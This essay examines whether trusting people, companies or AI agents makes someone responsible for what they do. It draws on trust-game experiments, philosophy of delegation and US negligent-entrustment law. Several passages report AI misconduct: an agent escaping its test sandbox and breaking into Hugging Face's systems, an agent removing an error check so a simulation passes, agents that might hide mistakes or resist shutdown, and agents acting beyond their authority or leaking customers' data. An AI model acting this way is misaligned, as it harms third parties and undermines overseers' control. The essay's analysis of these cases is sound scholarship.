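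Dunning and colleagues think the participants were following a norm of respect. Keeping the money would suggest that the partner was dishonest, and people are reluctant to insult a stranger. One experiment tested this by having some partners flip a coin instead of choosing, so their character no longer mattered. The coin gave participants slightly better odds, yet the proportion who handed over the money fell from 67 to 44 per cent. Participants also thought it less rude to keep the $5 when a coin would decide.

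Other results count against simpler explanations. Making the choice completely private did not reduce trust, so participants were probably not trying to impress the experimenter. Generosity does not seem to explain the trust either, since people were no more willing to bet on a coin flip when a win would also pay another person. In one set of studies, 41 per cent of those who trusted did not want to hand over the money or were unsure whether they wanted to, while only 18 per cent had similar doubts about whether they *should*.

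Dunning and colleagues ran another pair of studies, with 121 and 97 students, using the same payoffs in two differently described games. One was a trust game, and the other was modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, with both players choosing at the same time. In the trust game, 63 and 56 per cent of students took the risk, compared with 31 and 36 per cent in the other game. Students were also somewhat more pessimistic about their partners in the other game, which explains part of the gap but not most of it.

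The evidence is mixed. *Trust Games and Beyond* describes a brain-imaging study in which participants played 41 rounds against choices that real people had made and 41 against random choices by a computer. In both cases, another person received the partner's winnings. Participants trusted the computer 63 per cent of the time and the people only 49 per cent, though men accounted for the difference. They seem to have minded being cheated more than giving offence. Respect and fear of betrayal may both affect such choices, and their balance may depend on how the experimenters set up the game. Even in Dunning's own studies, the feeling that it would be worse to refuse than to trust explained only 13 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and expectations explained 9 per cent.

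Still, more than half of the participants in the early studies let a stranger decide what to do with $20, although many of them thought the odds were too poor. They knew nothing about the stranger's competence or honesty, and the stranger had neither a right to the money nor done anything to earn it. They did not want to imply that the stranger was a cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar motive in people who refuse to monitor others out of respect. Refusing to trust someone can therefore express a low opinion of them, even if trusting them does not express a high one.

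The participants' trust might still count as a judgement that strangers deserve the benefit of the doubt. But people owe that courtesy to everyone, so they can't use it to decide who should have power. It also has limits, since politeness might lead someone to risk $5 on a stranger but wouldn't lead many people to hand over their pension.

### Officials, friends and the forceps

A voter may distrust an official who won a fair election, expecting her to reward her donors and hide it, but still think it wrong to keep her out of office. So a person can accept that someone has a right to power without trusting them. Trust doesn't require accepting such a right either, since the members of Baier's death squad may trust one another completely with powers that, as they may well know, nobody has a right to exercise.

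Politicians sometimes try to separate trust from other criticisms. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) quotes Tony Blair, who insisted after the invasion of Iraq that the divisions over it were about judgement, not trust or integrity. But someone who thinks a prime minister was honest but mistaken about going to war still has a reason not to trust him with the next such decision, so integrity is only part of what makes a person fit for power.

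The same goes for friends. Hatherley mentions someone who trusts a friend, a dermatologist, to take out their wisdom teeth. The friend may be honest and mean well, but has never learned to do it and presumably doesn't want to. *Trust: A recipe* (2018) explains why trust would be misplaced here. It holds that to trust someone with an action one cares about, one must believe they are competent to do it and must approve of what one takes to be their will to do it. The dermatologist doesn't meet the first condition, and the known knave, though competent with a till, doesn't meet the second.

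Most trust games cannot show how people weigh competence and character, because returning money takes no skill. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *When does competence matter*, therefore designed a modified trust game to study the two together. They argue against treating trust as the sum of a separate score for each. A dermatologist's honesty, for instance, would not make up for not knowing how to pull a tooth.

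Having earned something doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the dermatologist is a friend who once nursed the patient through a terrible year. The patient may owe the friend a great deal, but that would be a strange reason to let them use the forceps. People can also think that someone has earned trust and still withhold it. *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* describes communities whose members ought to trust one another, and points out that a person may belong to such a community without receiving any trust. The others then ostracise someone who merits trust by the community's own standards.

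Institutions often give people discretion on different grounds. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory defines trust as a willingness to delegate under uncertainty after assessing the risk and limiting it. A laboratory that runs simulations on supercomputers gives a scientist access to its job scheduler through an approval process, rather than by judging the scientist's character. It logs what the scientist does and reviews it later. The trust depends partly on the chance of catching a mistake in time.

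The fitness reading matches the cases better than the others. People who trust an adult with a serious matter usually think that the adult is competent to handle it and will approach it in the right spirit. Therapeutic trust and the courtesy shown to strangers are exceptions, or at least borderline cases. But a judgement of fitness is narrower than the phrase "deserves power" suggests, because it concerns a particular matter. The subscriber who thinks an AI company is fit to help with letters has formed no opinion on whether it is fit to help an army choose targets, so the subscriber's trust does not include approval of the military work.

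### Whether a machine can be fit for trust

If trusting someone usually includes judging their will favourably, it is unclear how anyone could trust a machine. Jones's early account ruled out trusting machines because it limited trust to things that have wills.

Hatherley applies this to AI that diagnoses patients. He first argues that a doctor may wish a patient well or take the patient's interests to heart, but an AI system has no motives at all. Hardin had similarly said that he would not trust a fully programmed automaton in the usual sense, even if its programmers had designed it to discover and serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily.

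Hatherley also argues from obligations. A doctor who knowingly accepts a patient's trust takes on a duty, and others can blame the doctor for neglecting it. If an AI system misses a disease and the patient dies, blaming the system seems misguided, and people look instead to the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that trusting an AI is like trusting the sun to rise. The practical worry is that doctors will have to defer to AI systems once these become more accurate, and patients will then depend on something they can rely on but cannot trust.

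The comparison with the sun leaves out discretion. The sun has no options, whereas the AI agent in the builder's case chose whom to email and what to write. The user left these choices to the agent, and so gave it power in the sense that matters for the argument. The comparison is more accurate about motive, since an agent can choose effective ways to complete a task without caring about the user, let alone the builder.

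Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, argues that people do more than predict how machines will behave. Someone who merely thought a car would probably start should be puzzled when it does not, but people often get angry with the car. Similarly, someone may reasonably be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine rejects, because coins are supposed to work in vending machines, but not with a coin that lands tails when they bet on heads. Nickel thinks that someone who trusts a machine both considers it worth relying on and feels entitled to its performance, because that is what the machine is for.

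This sense of entitlement does not require anyone to have a duty. Someone who saves a document thinks the computer is supposed to keep it, and can be angry with the program if the document disappears, even if nobody did anything wrong. Nickel adds that showing that an attitude exists does not show that it is justified. Philosophers who deny free will may think that blame never makes sense, but they can't deny that people blame one another.

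If Nickel is right, people can trust machines, but this gives little support to the desert claim. The entitlement Nickel describes is the trustor's, such as a driver's feeling of being entitled to have the car start. The desert claim is about what the trustee deserves, and a driver who gets angry when the car won't start did not think the car deserved anything.

Other accounts don't require the machine to have a will, but they still involve giving it discretion. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes a later proposal of Nickel's for medical AI, in which a user gives a system discretion over something of value, expecting that the system will serve its purpose and that it ought to. The user trusts the system itself, but any blame for a failure goes to its designer. On another proposal, which Viehoff attributes to Ferrario and colleagues, a person trusts a system in a simple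 way by planning to rely on it without seeking further information about what it can do. This is close to Nguyen's unquestioning attitude. Neither requires a favourable judgement of the system, since a user may stop checking out of laziness and not only because the system has earned it.

Viehoff thinks the choice between these concepts is partly a matter of design, because people can decide what to use a word for. If everyone understood and used the same concept, it would not matter much whether it covered machines, but in practice people use the word in different ways. Restricting trust to agents then has a drawback that its defenders tend to overlook, because it also makes it harder to say that one *distrusts* a machine. The builder might want to say more than that the machine is unreliable, since it may have very reliably done exactly what the user asked, to the builder's detriment.

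### The company behind the machine

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue that people never trust an AI system by itself, but an arrangement that also includes institutions, professionals and means of holding people to account. They also warn that calling the product itself trustworthy can hide the moral responsibility of the people and institutions behind it.

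Nickel's objection to the general idea starts from the premise that we can trust someone to do something only if we can rely on them to do that very thing. A driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees built the car, but they don't fire the ignition, so the driver must be trusting the car to start.

The objection is weaker when a company keeps running the product it has sold. Honda's engineers finished their work before the driver started the car, but the supplier of an AI agent can still change the model, restrict its tools or shut it down. No employee decided to email the builder's customers, so the user trusted the software with that decision. The user also trusted the company to limit what the agent could do and to carry out any monitoring that might have caught the decision. A person may have good reason to trust only one of them.

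A company can satisfy the readings that were hard to apply to machines, because it can have a right to act under a licence or contract and can earn a reputation. It is more doubtful whether a company can have a good will, and the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks it can't. In *AI and Trust* (2023), he separates interpersonal trust, which depends on a friend's intentions, from social trust, which depends on strangers and organisations behaving predictably. A person can ask a friend to deliver a parcel or pay the post office to do it. Both may deliver it, but the post office does so because of laws, procedures and technology.

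Schneier fears that people will treat AI assistants as friends, though they are services. An assistant talks like a person, and its users may forget that the company behind it profits from what they tell it. They might not know whether it recommended a hotel because the hotel suited them or because the hotel had paid for the recommendation. Schneier calls such services "double agents" because they appear to work for the user while also working for their owners.

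In Schneier's view, every corporation is something like Hume's knave, behaving only as well as the law and its reputation require. This is probably too sweeping, since companies, including some hospitals, employ people with professional standards. But customers can seldom tell whether a company behaves well from principle or from fear of a lawsuit, so the problem of judging a knave by its record is worse with a company than with a cashier. Schneier proposes that governments give the companies that control AI legal duties of loyalty to their users, like those that doctors and lawyers have. Customers could then rely on the law without having to judge a company's character.

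### Power without consequences

Law and reputation also put pressure on people. DeBardeleben argues that institutions rely heavily on this pressure when they delegate to humans, and that it has no equivalent for AI systems. Someone who misuses authority may lose a job, a licence or their freedom, and knows this before acting. Operators can retrain an AI system or switch it off after a failure, but these are repairs, and the system has no career or anything else to lose that would hold it back. DeBardeleben calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

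In one of DeBardeleben's examples, an AI agent is assigned to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could get the simulation to finish by loosening the accuracy requirement or removing the check that shows something is wrong. A scientist who did the same would know that colleagues might find out and stop trusting the scientist's work. The agent may avoid the shortcut because of its training or because a monitor blocks it. But even if it correctly predicts that the change will hide an error, it has no future of its own to worry about.

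DeBardeleben also discusses a real incident from July 2026, when an AI agent escaped from its test environment during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, had weakened its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on barriers that failed. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the agent "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the goal that people had given it. The agent had power over Hugging Face's systems, but nobody had meant to give it this power or judged that it deserved it.

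One could object that none of this is new, since autopilots don't fear dismissal either, and people hold airlines and manufacturers to account for them. DeBardeleben partly agrees and does not want to shift blame from companies to software, but argues that a company's liability can prevent harm only if it leads the company to take precautions before the system acts. These include limiting what the system can change, keeping its actions reversible, and never letting the same process propose, approve and audit an action. A system that can alter files and submit jobs needs far more of these precautions than one that only summarises logs.

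Someone might also try to remove the asymmetry by building AI systems that have something to lose. DeBardeleben thinks this could make matters worse, because a system that wanted to keep its position would have a reason to hide its mistakes or resist being shut down. Human employees sometimes hide their mistakes for the same reason.

Fear of punishment restrains people but not AI systems. This difference matters for safety, but it doesn't show that people deserve power and machines don't. Fear of punishment gives others a reason to rely on a person, just as a camera gives a manager a reason to rely on a cashier, but someone who would behave well without that fear seems to deserve power more, not less. The difference does show that a person's record and a machine's record are different kinds of evidence. A scientist's three years of honest work reflect their character, their fear of getting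 caught, or both. Fear can't explain an AI system's three years of good results, but those results may depend on safeguards around the system, which an operator could remove at any time.

In 2026, developers and governments restricted access to AI models even when the models behaved well. DeBardeleben describes how Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after finding low levels of misbehaviour in them. The company still warned that their hacking abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards, and offered the less restricted model, Mythos, only through a "trusted-access" programme. The US government later barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic briefly suspended both for everyone because it couldn't check nationalities in real time. After the government lifted the restriction, Mythos was at first available only to approved American organisations.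 The word "trusted" in the programme's name refers to the customers, who got access because someone had approved them. That is closer to having a right to power than to having earned it.

Many people who depend on AI will not have judged that its power is deserved. Schneier compares them to residents who must trust the local police because there is no other force in town, then corrects the wording to say that they have no choice but to *entrust* themselves. A patient whose only hospital uses a diagnostic AI may be in the same position as the parents Baier describes, who were suspicious of day care but had to keep using it.

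## How using, paying, authorising and endorsing give power

Trust gives the trustee access, money or reputation only when someone acts on it. Step 2 of the argument is therefore about acts, and different acts give different kinds of power.

### Permissions

A permission gives someone a particular ability, usually at once. A user who connects an email account to an AI agent lets it read old messages, find addresses and write in the user's name. The user can normally withdraw the permission, but this doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending emails.

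Permissions also tend to be broader than the task requires, as access to the email account was in the builder's case. Developers share responsibility for this, since they decide which permissions to offer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not grow automatically with its abilities. Users cannot limit an agent to a single correspondent if the company only lets them connect the whole account.

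### What people hand over to agents, and what they regret

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine tasks from different areas of life and said how much of each they would want AI to do if it could do the whole task. They chose "the entire amount" in 15 per cent of cases and "none" in 16 per cent. They most wanted to delegate travel and communication, and least wanted to delegate emotional support.

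Some people wanted the agent to do the work but leave the final decision to them. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues describe a general preference for this kind of limited autonomy, but only about 9 per cent of the written answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. In one of five tasks, it emailed a professor without showing the student the message first. On five-point scales, the students rated their trust in the agent at 3.10 for this task and their wish for it to ask first at 4.65. For a task in which the agent identified the right version of an assignment to submit, the ratings were 3.80 and 2.40, although a mistake could have lowered their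 grade. The students could still check the file themselves but could not recall the email.

Most of the students thought the email was adequate, but all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. The study calls this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent did something its user would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, and still thought it should have paused for a review. But the instruction had already given the agent the power to send the email.

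In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They found 6,623 reports of agents carrying out tasks in ways their users had not expected. In about 16 per cent of these, the agent misjudged the limits of its authority, most often by doing work outside the task or taking a serious step without asking. People tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences, so these figures do not show how often agents overstep.

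The researchers then showed 73 experienced users descriptions of such failures. The failures that users rated most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure rated it less serious than those who hadn't, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to cope, for example by reviewing every change before accepting it. But the study recruited people who often use agents, so it probably missed those who gave up after a bad experience.

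### Money, data and habit

Unlike a permission, money can be used for almost anything. Someone may subscribe to a chatbot for help with letters, but the company that runs it can spend the payment on the chatbot, on salaries or on its work for the army, and the subscriber has no say in this. How much difference one subscription makes is a separate question.

Trust seems to matter more for whether people will pay than for how much. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about 50 per cent higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. Among those willing to pay, expected savings predicted the amount but trust did not. A distrustful customer who expects to save money may therefore pay as much as a trusting one.

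People who use a free service still give the company information. The company can see what they ask for and where its product fails, and may use this to improve the product if its terms allow. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI laboratories hold most of the data on how people use AI. It let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations with its model Claude, but showed them only aggregated results. This restriction is a valuable protection for users' privacy, but it also means that outsiders can learn about AI use only with the company's cooperation.

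Habit gives a company power by making its product harder to leave. Someone who has used an agent for two years may have forgotten how to do their accounts without it, and a rival product would have to learn their preferences from scratch. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, even after allowing for differences in trust. This doesn't prove that use creates the preference, since people who like handing a task over are likely to try AI for it sooner. But if use does create it, a company can keep its power over customers who no longer trust the company.

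### Endorsement and the transitivity of trust

An endorsement gives power through the people who hear it. If the subscriber's praise persuades ten friends to sign up, the company gains their payments and data as well. The friends may reason that because they trust the subscriber and the subscriber trusts the company, they should trust the company too. This treats trust as transitive, as height comparisons are. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cat, Ann must be taller than Cat.

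Alfano (2016), in *A note on the topology of trust*, discusses an example from that year's American presidential election. Two-thirds of registered voters told pollsters they did not trust Hillary Clinton. Bernie Sanders, her main rival for the Democratic nomination, then endorsed her, and one of his delegates said this had changed his mind: "If he trusts her, I trust her."

Alfano thinks the delegate had a reason to trust Clinton, though not a conclusive one. People who are good at something are usually better than average at judging who else is good at it, as pianists are at judging pianists. And someone who wishes us well is unlikely to advise us to trust a person they expect to betray us. But a supporter who was already sure that Clinton was untrustworthy now had a reason to doubt Sanders for endorsing her, and some of his supporters booed him. Endorsers therefore risk losing some of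 the trust that others have in them, which customers don't risk by paying a bill.

Reliance is transitive. In an example from *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, an airline passenger relies on the pilot, who relies on the ground crew, so the passenger also relies on the ground crew, knowingly or not. But a person can trust a friend and distrust the friend's sister, even if the friend trusts her. The essay argues that trust isn't working as it should in that case, and anyone who learned that the friend told the sister everything would probably stop sharing secrets with the friend.

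Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, explain several ways the inference can fail. A patient may trust a doctor's medical skill but ignore the doctor's choice of mechanic, because mechanics are always cheating the doctor. Even within one profession, being good at the work is different from being good at judging others who do it. The person who vouches for someone may also contribute to that person's success. Mary may successfully leave conference registration to Peter because she is there to step in if he struggles, and someone who hires Peter without Mary lacks that backup.

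People may also give better treatment to the person who recommends them than to others. *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives the example of Bob, who honestly recommends Carol's garage to Alice because he has always had excellent service there. But Carol is attracted to Bob, and Alice gets a worse deal. A company that gives a well-known reviewer special attention could mislead the reviewer's audience in the same way.

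Each extra person in a chain also adds risk. *The transitivity of trust* describes a friend who asks to share a secret with a friend of their own. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of letting the secret out, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or just under 2 per cent. The essay suggests that most people would feel much less secure than this calculation implies, perhaps because they trust their friends' loyalty more than their friends' judgement of other people.

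Christianson is mainly concerned with risks that people cannot see. If Alice automatically trusts everyone Bob trusts, and Bob doesn't tell her who they are, she may end up trusting someone she knows to be a thief. An AI agent that passes parts of a task to other agents can put its user in a similar position.

An endorsement gives power whenever people act on it, even if they should have been more cautious. The subscriber's friends might wrongly conclude from a few good letters that the company is sound in general, and pay for subscriptions of their own. Even if they concluded only that the chatbot writes good letters, their payments would help support the whole company, including its military work.

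### Trustification

Organisations can also benefit from the appearance of trust. In *Trustification*, Benjamin (2024) uses the title term for a process that extracts legitimacy from people by creating the conditions of trust without the relationships that would justify it. In the *Conclusion* (2024) to the same book, Benjamin argues that when trust is missing, promoters of technology measure substitutes for it and expect people to act as if they trusted, and that this consolidates the power of those who design and deploy the technology.

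Suppose a city moves housing applications to an app and closes its public counter. A year later it announces that 95 per cent of applicants use the app, calls this a sign of public trust, and cites the figure when it buys a similar system for school places. The figure includes applicants who hated the app but had no other way to apply. Their use of it has helped the city justify expanding the technology.

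Benjamin also holds that trusting technology is virtually impossible, because people can't tell whom or what they are trusting among so many connected products and organisations. The city example doesn't require such a strong claim, which is also hard to reconcile with Nguyen's climber, who trusts a rope. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis argues that narratives and rhetoric are among the things that connect trust with AI, as are regulation and the network of people and companies behind a system. The city made the simpler mistake of counting use as trust, when a survey would at least have let the applicants disagree.

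### Using without trusting

The table distinguishes trust from use by comparing four self-employed accountants who are deciding whether to let an AI agent work on their clients' files.

| | Uses the agent | Does not use the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts it** | The first accountant thinks it is reliable and connects it to the files. The agent gains access, and its maker gains fees and data. | The second thinks it is reliable but is about to retire and has no work for it. Neither the agent nor its maker gains anything. |
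| **Does not trust it** | The third thinks it is careless, but the clients insist on it. The agent and its maker gain the same access, fees and data as from the first. | The fourth thinks it is careless and keeps doing the books by hand. Neither the agent nor its maker gains anything. |

The third accountant is a reluctant user, like the parents who distrust day-care centres but need them. Christianson mentions the phrase "compulsive trust" for a similar situation in computing, where people must trust large parts of a system before they can do anything with it. Christianson adds that such users may only be committing themselves to act as if they trusted the system's designer, which describes the accountant better.

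If step 3 is correct, it applies to both accountants who use the agent and to neither of the others. Responsibility therefore seems to come from granting power rather than from trusting. The reluctant accountant may have a better excuse, but needs one only because connecting the files gave the agent power.

Endorsers do not fit neatly into the table, because they can give power without using the product. The retiring accountant would do this by recommending the agent to former colleagues. A celebrity paid to praise the agent might not use or trust it, but could bring in far more customers than any of the accountants.

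### What trust adds

Trust can still affect how much power someone gives. The reluctant accountant might require the agent to ask before every action, and might read each email before approving it. The agent would then only make suggestions, so it would have much less discretionary power than if it worked unchecked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person, at least beyond a certain point. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, trust had the strongest link with how much people wanted to hand over. Each extra point of trust went with wanting almost half a point more automation, on five-point scales.

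Experienced users may change how they check an agent as well as how much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without approving its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening. Trust may not explain all of the change, since the default setting asks users to approve every action and some may have taken time to change it.

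Interrupting an agent works well for programming, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of the code. It works less well for email, because the agent may have sent a message before the user sees it. Interrupting also requires the user to notice the problem, and the users in the study by Mittal and colleagues expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice.

People who trust a company may also share its purpose. Some customers pay an AI company partly because they believe in what it is trying to build and want it to succeed, which seems to involve them more deeply than just buying a product. But trust and shared purpose can exist separately. The subscriber who trusts the chatbot may only want good letters, while an investor may badly want the company to succeed despite distrusting its managers.

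Visible trust can reassure other people. In Simpson's example of the ruthless politician, her ally signals that all is well by trusting her. A surgeon who lets a hospital's AI read the surgeon's own scans may reassure patients more than an advertisement would. However, patients see only what the surgeon does, so a surgeon who distrusts the system but has no choice sends the same signal. Reluctant users can at least correct this impression by saying publicly why they use the system.

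### People who never agreed

Someone who lets an agent manage their savings risks their own money, which people are generally entitled to do. But the builder never agreed to deal with an agent, and the user had no authority to agree on the builder's behalf. The neighbour also had no chance to check the sitter's references, set conditions or take back the keys.

A single permission often gives power over both the user's affairs and other people's. An email account contains what friends and colleagues have written in confidence, as well as the user's own messages. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit post in which an agent revealed real customers' names, reservation times and party sizes. Those customers had probably never heard of the agent. A payment, by contrast, affects outsiders only through later decisions, in the subscriber's case those of the company and the army.

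It is hard to tell how often agents affect outsiders. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, studying conversations for Anthropic, found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of them, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Some of these tasks may have affected only the user. In its own study of nearly a million actions by agents, Anthropic found that 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made the classifications behind both figures, and it could not always tell whether an agent's actions were real or part of a test.

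It is also unclear how much users consider other people when they delegate. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much each task affected the well-being of people the respondent cared about, and found no clear link between this and how much the respondent wanted to delegate. They did not ask about strangers. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* strongly preferred to approve an email to a professor before it was sent, but their own reputation was at stake, which gave them a reason to check for anything that might offend. A user in a dispute with a builder has less reason to check whether the agent's emails are fair to the builder.

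## Responsibility for what a delegate does

Step 3 is most plausible when one person authorises another to act on their behalf. If giving power can ever make a person responsible for someone else's conduct, it should do so here, since the delegate does something at least partly because the delegator asked for it. A customer who pays a company only helps it do whatever it does.

### Supplying the purpose of someone else's act

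In *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability*, the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward (2022) argues that a delegate's wrongdoing can belong partly to the delegator. In the main example, an Olympic athlete called Contender hires a thug called Goon to injure a rival so that she can't compete. Goon promises to do it and keeps the promise.

1. Acting on a decision involves two jobs, weighing up reasons and carrying out the result.
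2. One person usually does both, but two people can divide them. Contender does the weighing, and Goon does the carrying out.
3. Goon's promise gives Goon what the legal philosopher Joseph Raz called a protected reason. This is a reason to injure the rival, backed by a reason to disregard most of the considerations against it.
4. Because Goon's job is to carry out Contender's decision, Contender's reasons determine the purpose of the assault, which is to win Contender a medal.
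5. A bad purpose can make an act wrong, or worse than it would otherwise be. Contender is accountable for the assault having this purpose, so the rival can rightly resent Contender as well as Goon.

In the chapter *Establishing a Division of Agential Labor*, Bazargan-Forward argues that agreements, requests and joint activities can divide the two jobs just as a promise does, even though nobody is bound to grant a request. A homeowner who asks a friend to feed the cat has therefore done enough to divide them.

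The conclusion covers only Contender's accountability for the purpose of the assault, as Blomberg explains in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (2024). Contender is accountable for the assault itself for the familiar reason that hiring Goon brought it about.

The theory is most promising when many people each contribute very little. Suppose a villain collects hundreds of small donations to hire an assassin, and raises so much that no single donation makes a difference. Under the theory, each donor is accountable for the purpose of the hiring, because each gave money for that purpose and accepted the villain's promise to carry it out. Blomberg agrees that the donors are not innocent, but thinks they should answer for the hiring itself. Either way, the theory doesn't apply to the chatbot subscriber, who never asked the company to help an army and was never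 promised that it would.

### When the instruction makes no difference

Bazargan-Forward holds that a delegator can supply the purpose of a delegate's act even if the instruction did not influence the act. In one example, an assassin is already planning to kill a politician for a client who pays well. The assassin accepts a second, badly paid offer from someone called Mastermind to do the same killing, forgets about it, and kills the politician as planned. Bazargan-Forward considers Mastermind accountable for the murder because the promise was still in force and the assassin did what it required.

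Blomberg thinks Mastermind only tried to have the politician killed. Someone might decide to go to the gym next week to sleep better, forget the decision, and then go because a poster made them want a six-pack. They have done what they decided to do, but not in order to sleep better. Blomberg adds that Contender presumably cannot change the purpose of the assault after it happens but before Goon's trial. This is easy to explain if Contender's reasons have to bring the assault about, but hard if the agreement is enough by itself.

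If accountability doesn't require a causal link, it is also unclear who escapes it. Bernstein, in *Reasons and Luck*, imagines two masterminds who each hire a gunman to kill the same politician. One bullet kills him, and the other flies through the space where he was standing a moment earlier. Both masterminds supplied a purpose, so both would seem accountable for the death. In defence, Bazargan-Forward says that philosophers disagree about whether such luck can reduce what a person is accountable for. But the mastermind whose gunman missed can be just as wicked as the other and still have failed. It seems safer to say that delegators are accountable for what their instructions bring about, which is close to Blomberg's view.

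A further difficulty is that Bazargan-Forward's delegator makes the decisions and leaves the delegate to carry them out, whereas Baier's trustor also hands over much of the deciding. If a homeowner says only "deal with whatever comes up", most of what the sitter does will reflect the sitter's own reasons. Miguel Garcia-Godinez, in *Proxy Responsibility* (2026), objects that the theory fits servants who take orders but not lawyers or estate agents, who are independent people with their own reasons for acting. The theory therefore applies best when the delegator entrusts the delegate with little discretion.

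### Acting within the authority given

On Garcia-Godinez's account, selling a house through an estate agent consists of two acts: the seller authorises the agent, and the agent makes the sale. Both take part intentionally. If both knew, or ought to have known, about a defect in the house, both deserve blame. Either may have an excuse, such as ignorance that was not their fault.

Who owes compensation depends on whether the delegate kept within the authority given. A company that authorises a spokesperson to announce that its products meet legal requirements must pay for any harm the announcement causes. If the spokesperson ignores the company's instructions, the statement counts as the spokesperson's own and the spokesperson owes the compensation, though the company may also be liable if it supervised the spokesperson badly.

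People can authorise only what they are entitled to do themselves. I cannot authorise an agent to sell my neighbour's house, and Garcia-Godinez thinks nobody can authorise a killing for the same reason. This account therefore doesn't cover Contender and Goon, whose case is one of complicity. Most people who trust a delegate want something done that they are entitled to do themselves, such as feeding the cat, so the account fits them better than the example of a hired thug does.

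### Choosing and supervising badly

A rival view is that the delegate's conduct never becomes the delegator's. Delegators answer only for their own carelessness in choosing, equipping or supervising the person they rely on. American courts apply a version of this idea under the name of negligent entrustment. In *Cindy Lockhart, et al vs. Susan Carlyle*, a Missouri appeal court listed what an injured person has to prove:

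- the person who received the thing was incompetent to use it, because of age, inexperience, habitual recklessness or something similar;
- the person who supplied it knew this or had reason to know it;
- the supplier entrusted a movable object, such as a car, to that person;
- the supplier's negligence combined with the recipient's conduct to cause the injury.

Courts draw these rules from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Penn State's *Negligent Entrustment* quotes a section that also covers letting someone engage in an activity one controls when that person is likely to create an unreasonable risk to others. That wording could cover letting someone use a garden as well as lending them a car.

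One case shows how far this responsibility can extend. In 1984, Luella Wilson, an elderly widow in Vermont, provided $6,300 for her grandnephew Willard Stuart to buy a car around his 18th birthday. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that she knew he had no driver's licence. Three weeks later, after a night of drinking heavily and smoking marijuana, he drove off a bridge. A passenger, Mark Vince, was paralysed and later lost a leg. Vince sued Wilson, saying she had also known that Stuart used drugs, and a jury ordered her to pay $950,000.

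*Vermont Suit Raises Liability Issue*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that the state's Supreme Court backed the finding against Wilson. In *Vince v. Wilson*, Mahady (1989) wrote for the court that the case required it to refine its definition of negligent entrustment. Wilson had paid for the car but never owned it or handed over any keys, so in Vermont supplying the money can be enough to make someone liable. According to vLex's *Elements Defined*, Colorado's supreme court limits the rule to people who possess the thing, or have a right to possess it, and supply it directly. A relative who only paid would presumably not be liable there.

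The supplier's knowledge must also be fairly specific. In a later Vermont case, a dealer had sold a snow machine to a woman it knew to be an alcoholic who had recently started drinking again. The court held that this knowledge fell far short of what the rule requires. The dealer had no direct knowledge that she was drunk, and nobody had mentioned plans to drink.

The case closest to trust involves borrowed car keys. Claims Journal's *Vermont High Court Rules in Borrowed Car Death* (2013) reports that Seth Colby gave Kim Lamotte the keys to a car. Lamotte promised not to drive it, saying he only wanted to unload some boxes and listen to the radio. He died in an accident, and his family sued Colby. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Colby and Lamotte* (2013), the Vermont Supreme Court sent the case back for a judge or jury to decide whether it had been reasonable to believe the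 promise.

In the argument, the trustor shares responsibility because they acted on trust. Trust has the opposite role in the Colby case. Reasonable trust would be a defence, and Colby would be negligent only for believing the promise without good reason.

### Paying without being at fault

Vicarious liability can make a delivery firm pay for its driver's mistake even if the firm itself was not at fault. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) explains that the law can make parents liable for their children and owners for their animals in the same way, partly because they have some control and should have an incentive to prevent harm. Lawmakers less often use another reason, that those who benefit from an activity should bear some of its costs.

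Garcia-Godinez describes the employee as the author of a careless act and says the employer owns only its consequences. So employers' liability supports step 3 if "responsibility" means owing compensation, but not if it means deserving blame. This liability also depends on an employment relationship, which a firm has with the staff it sends to look after houses, but a homeowner doesn't have with an acquaintance who feeds the cat as a favour.

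### Four fires

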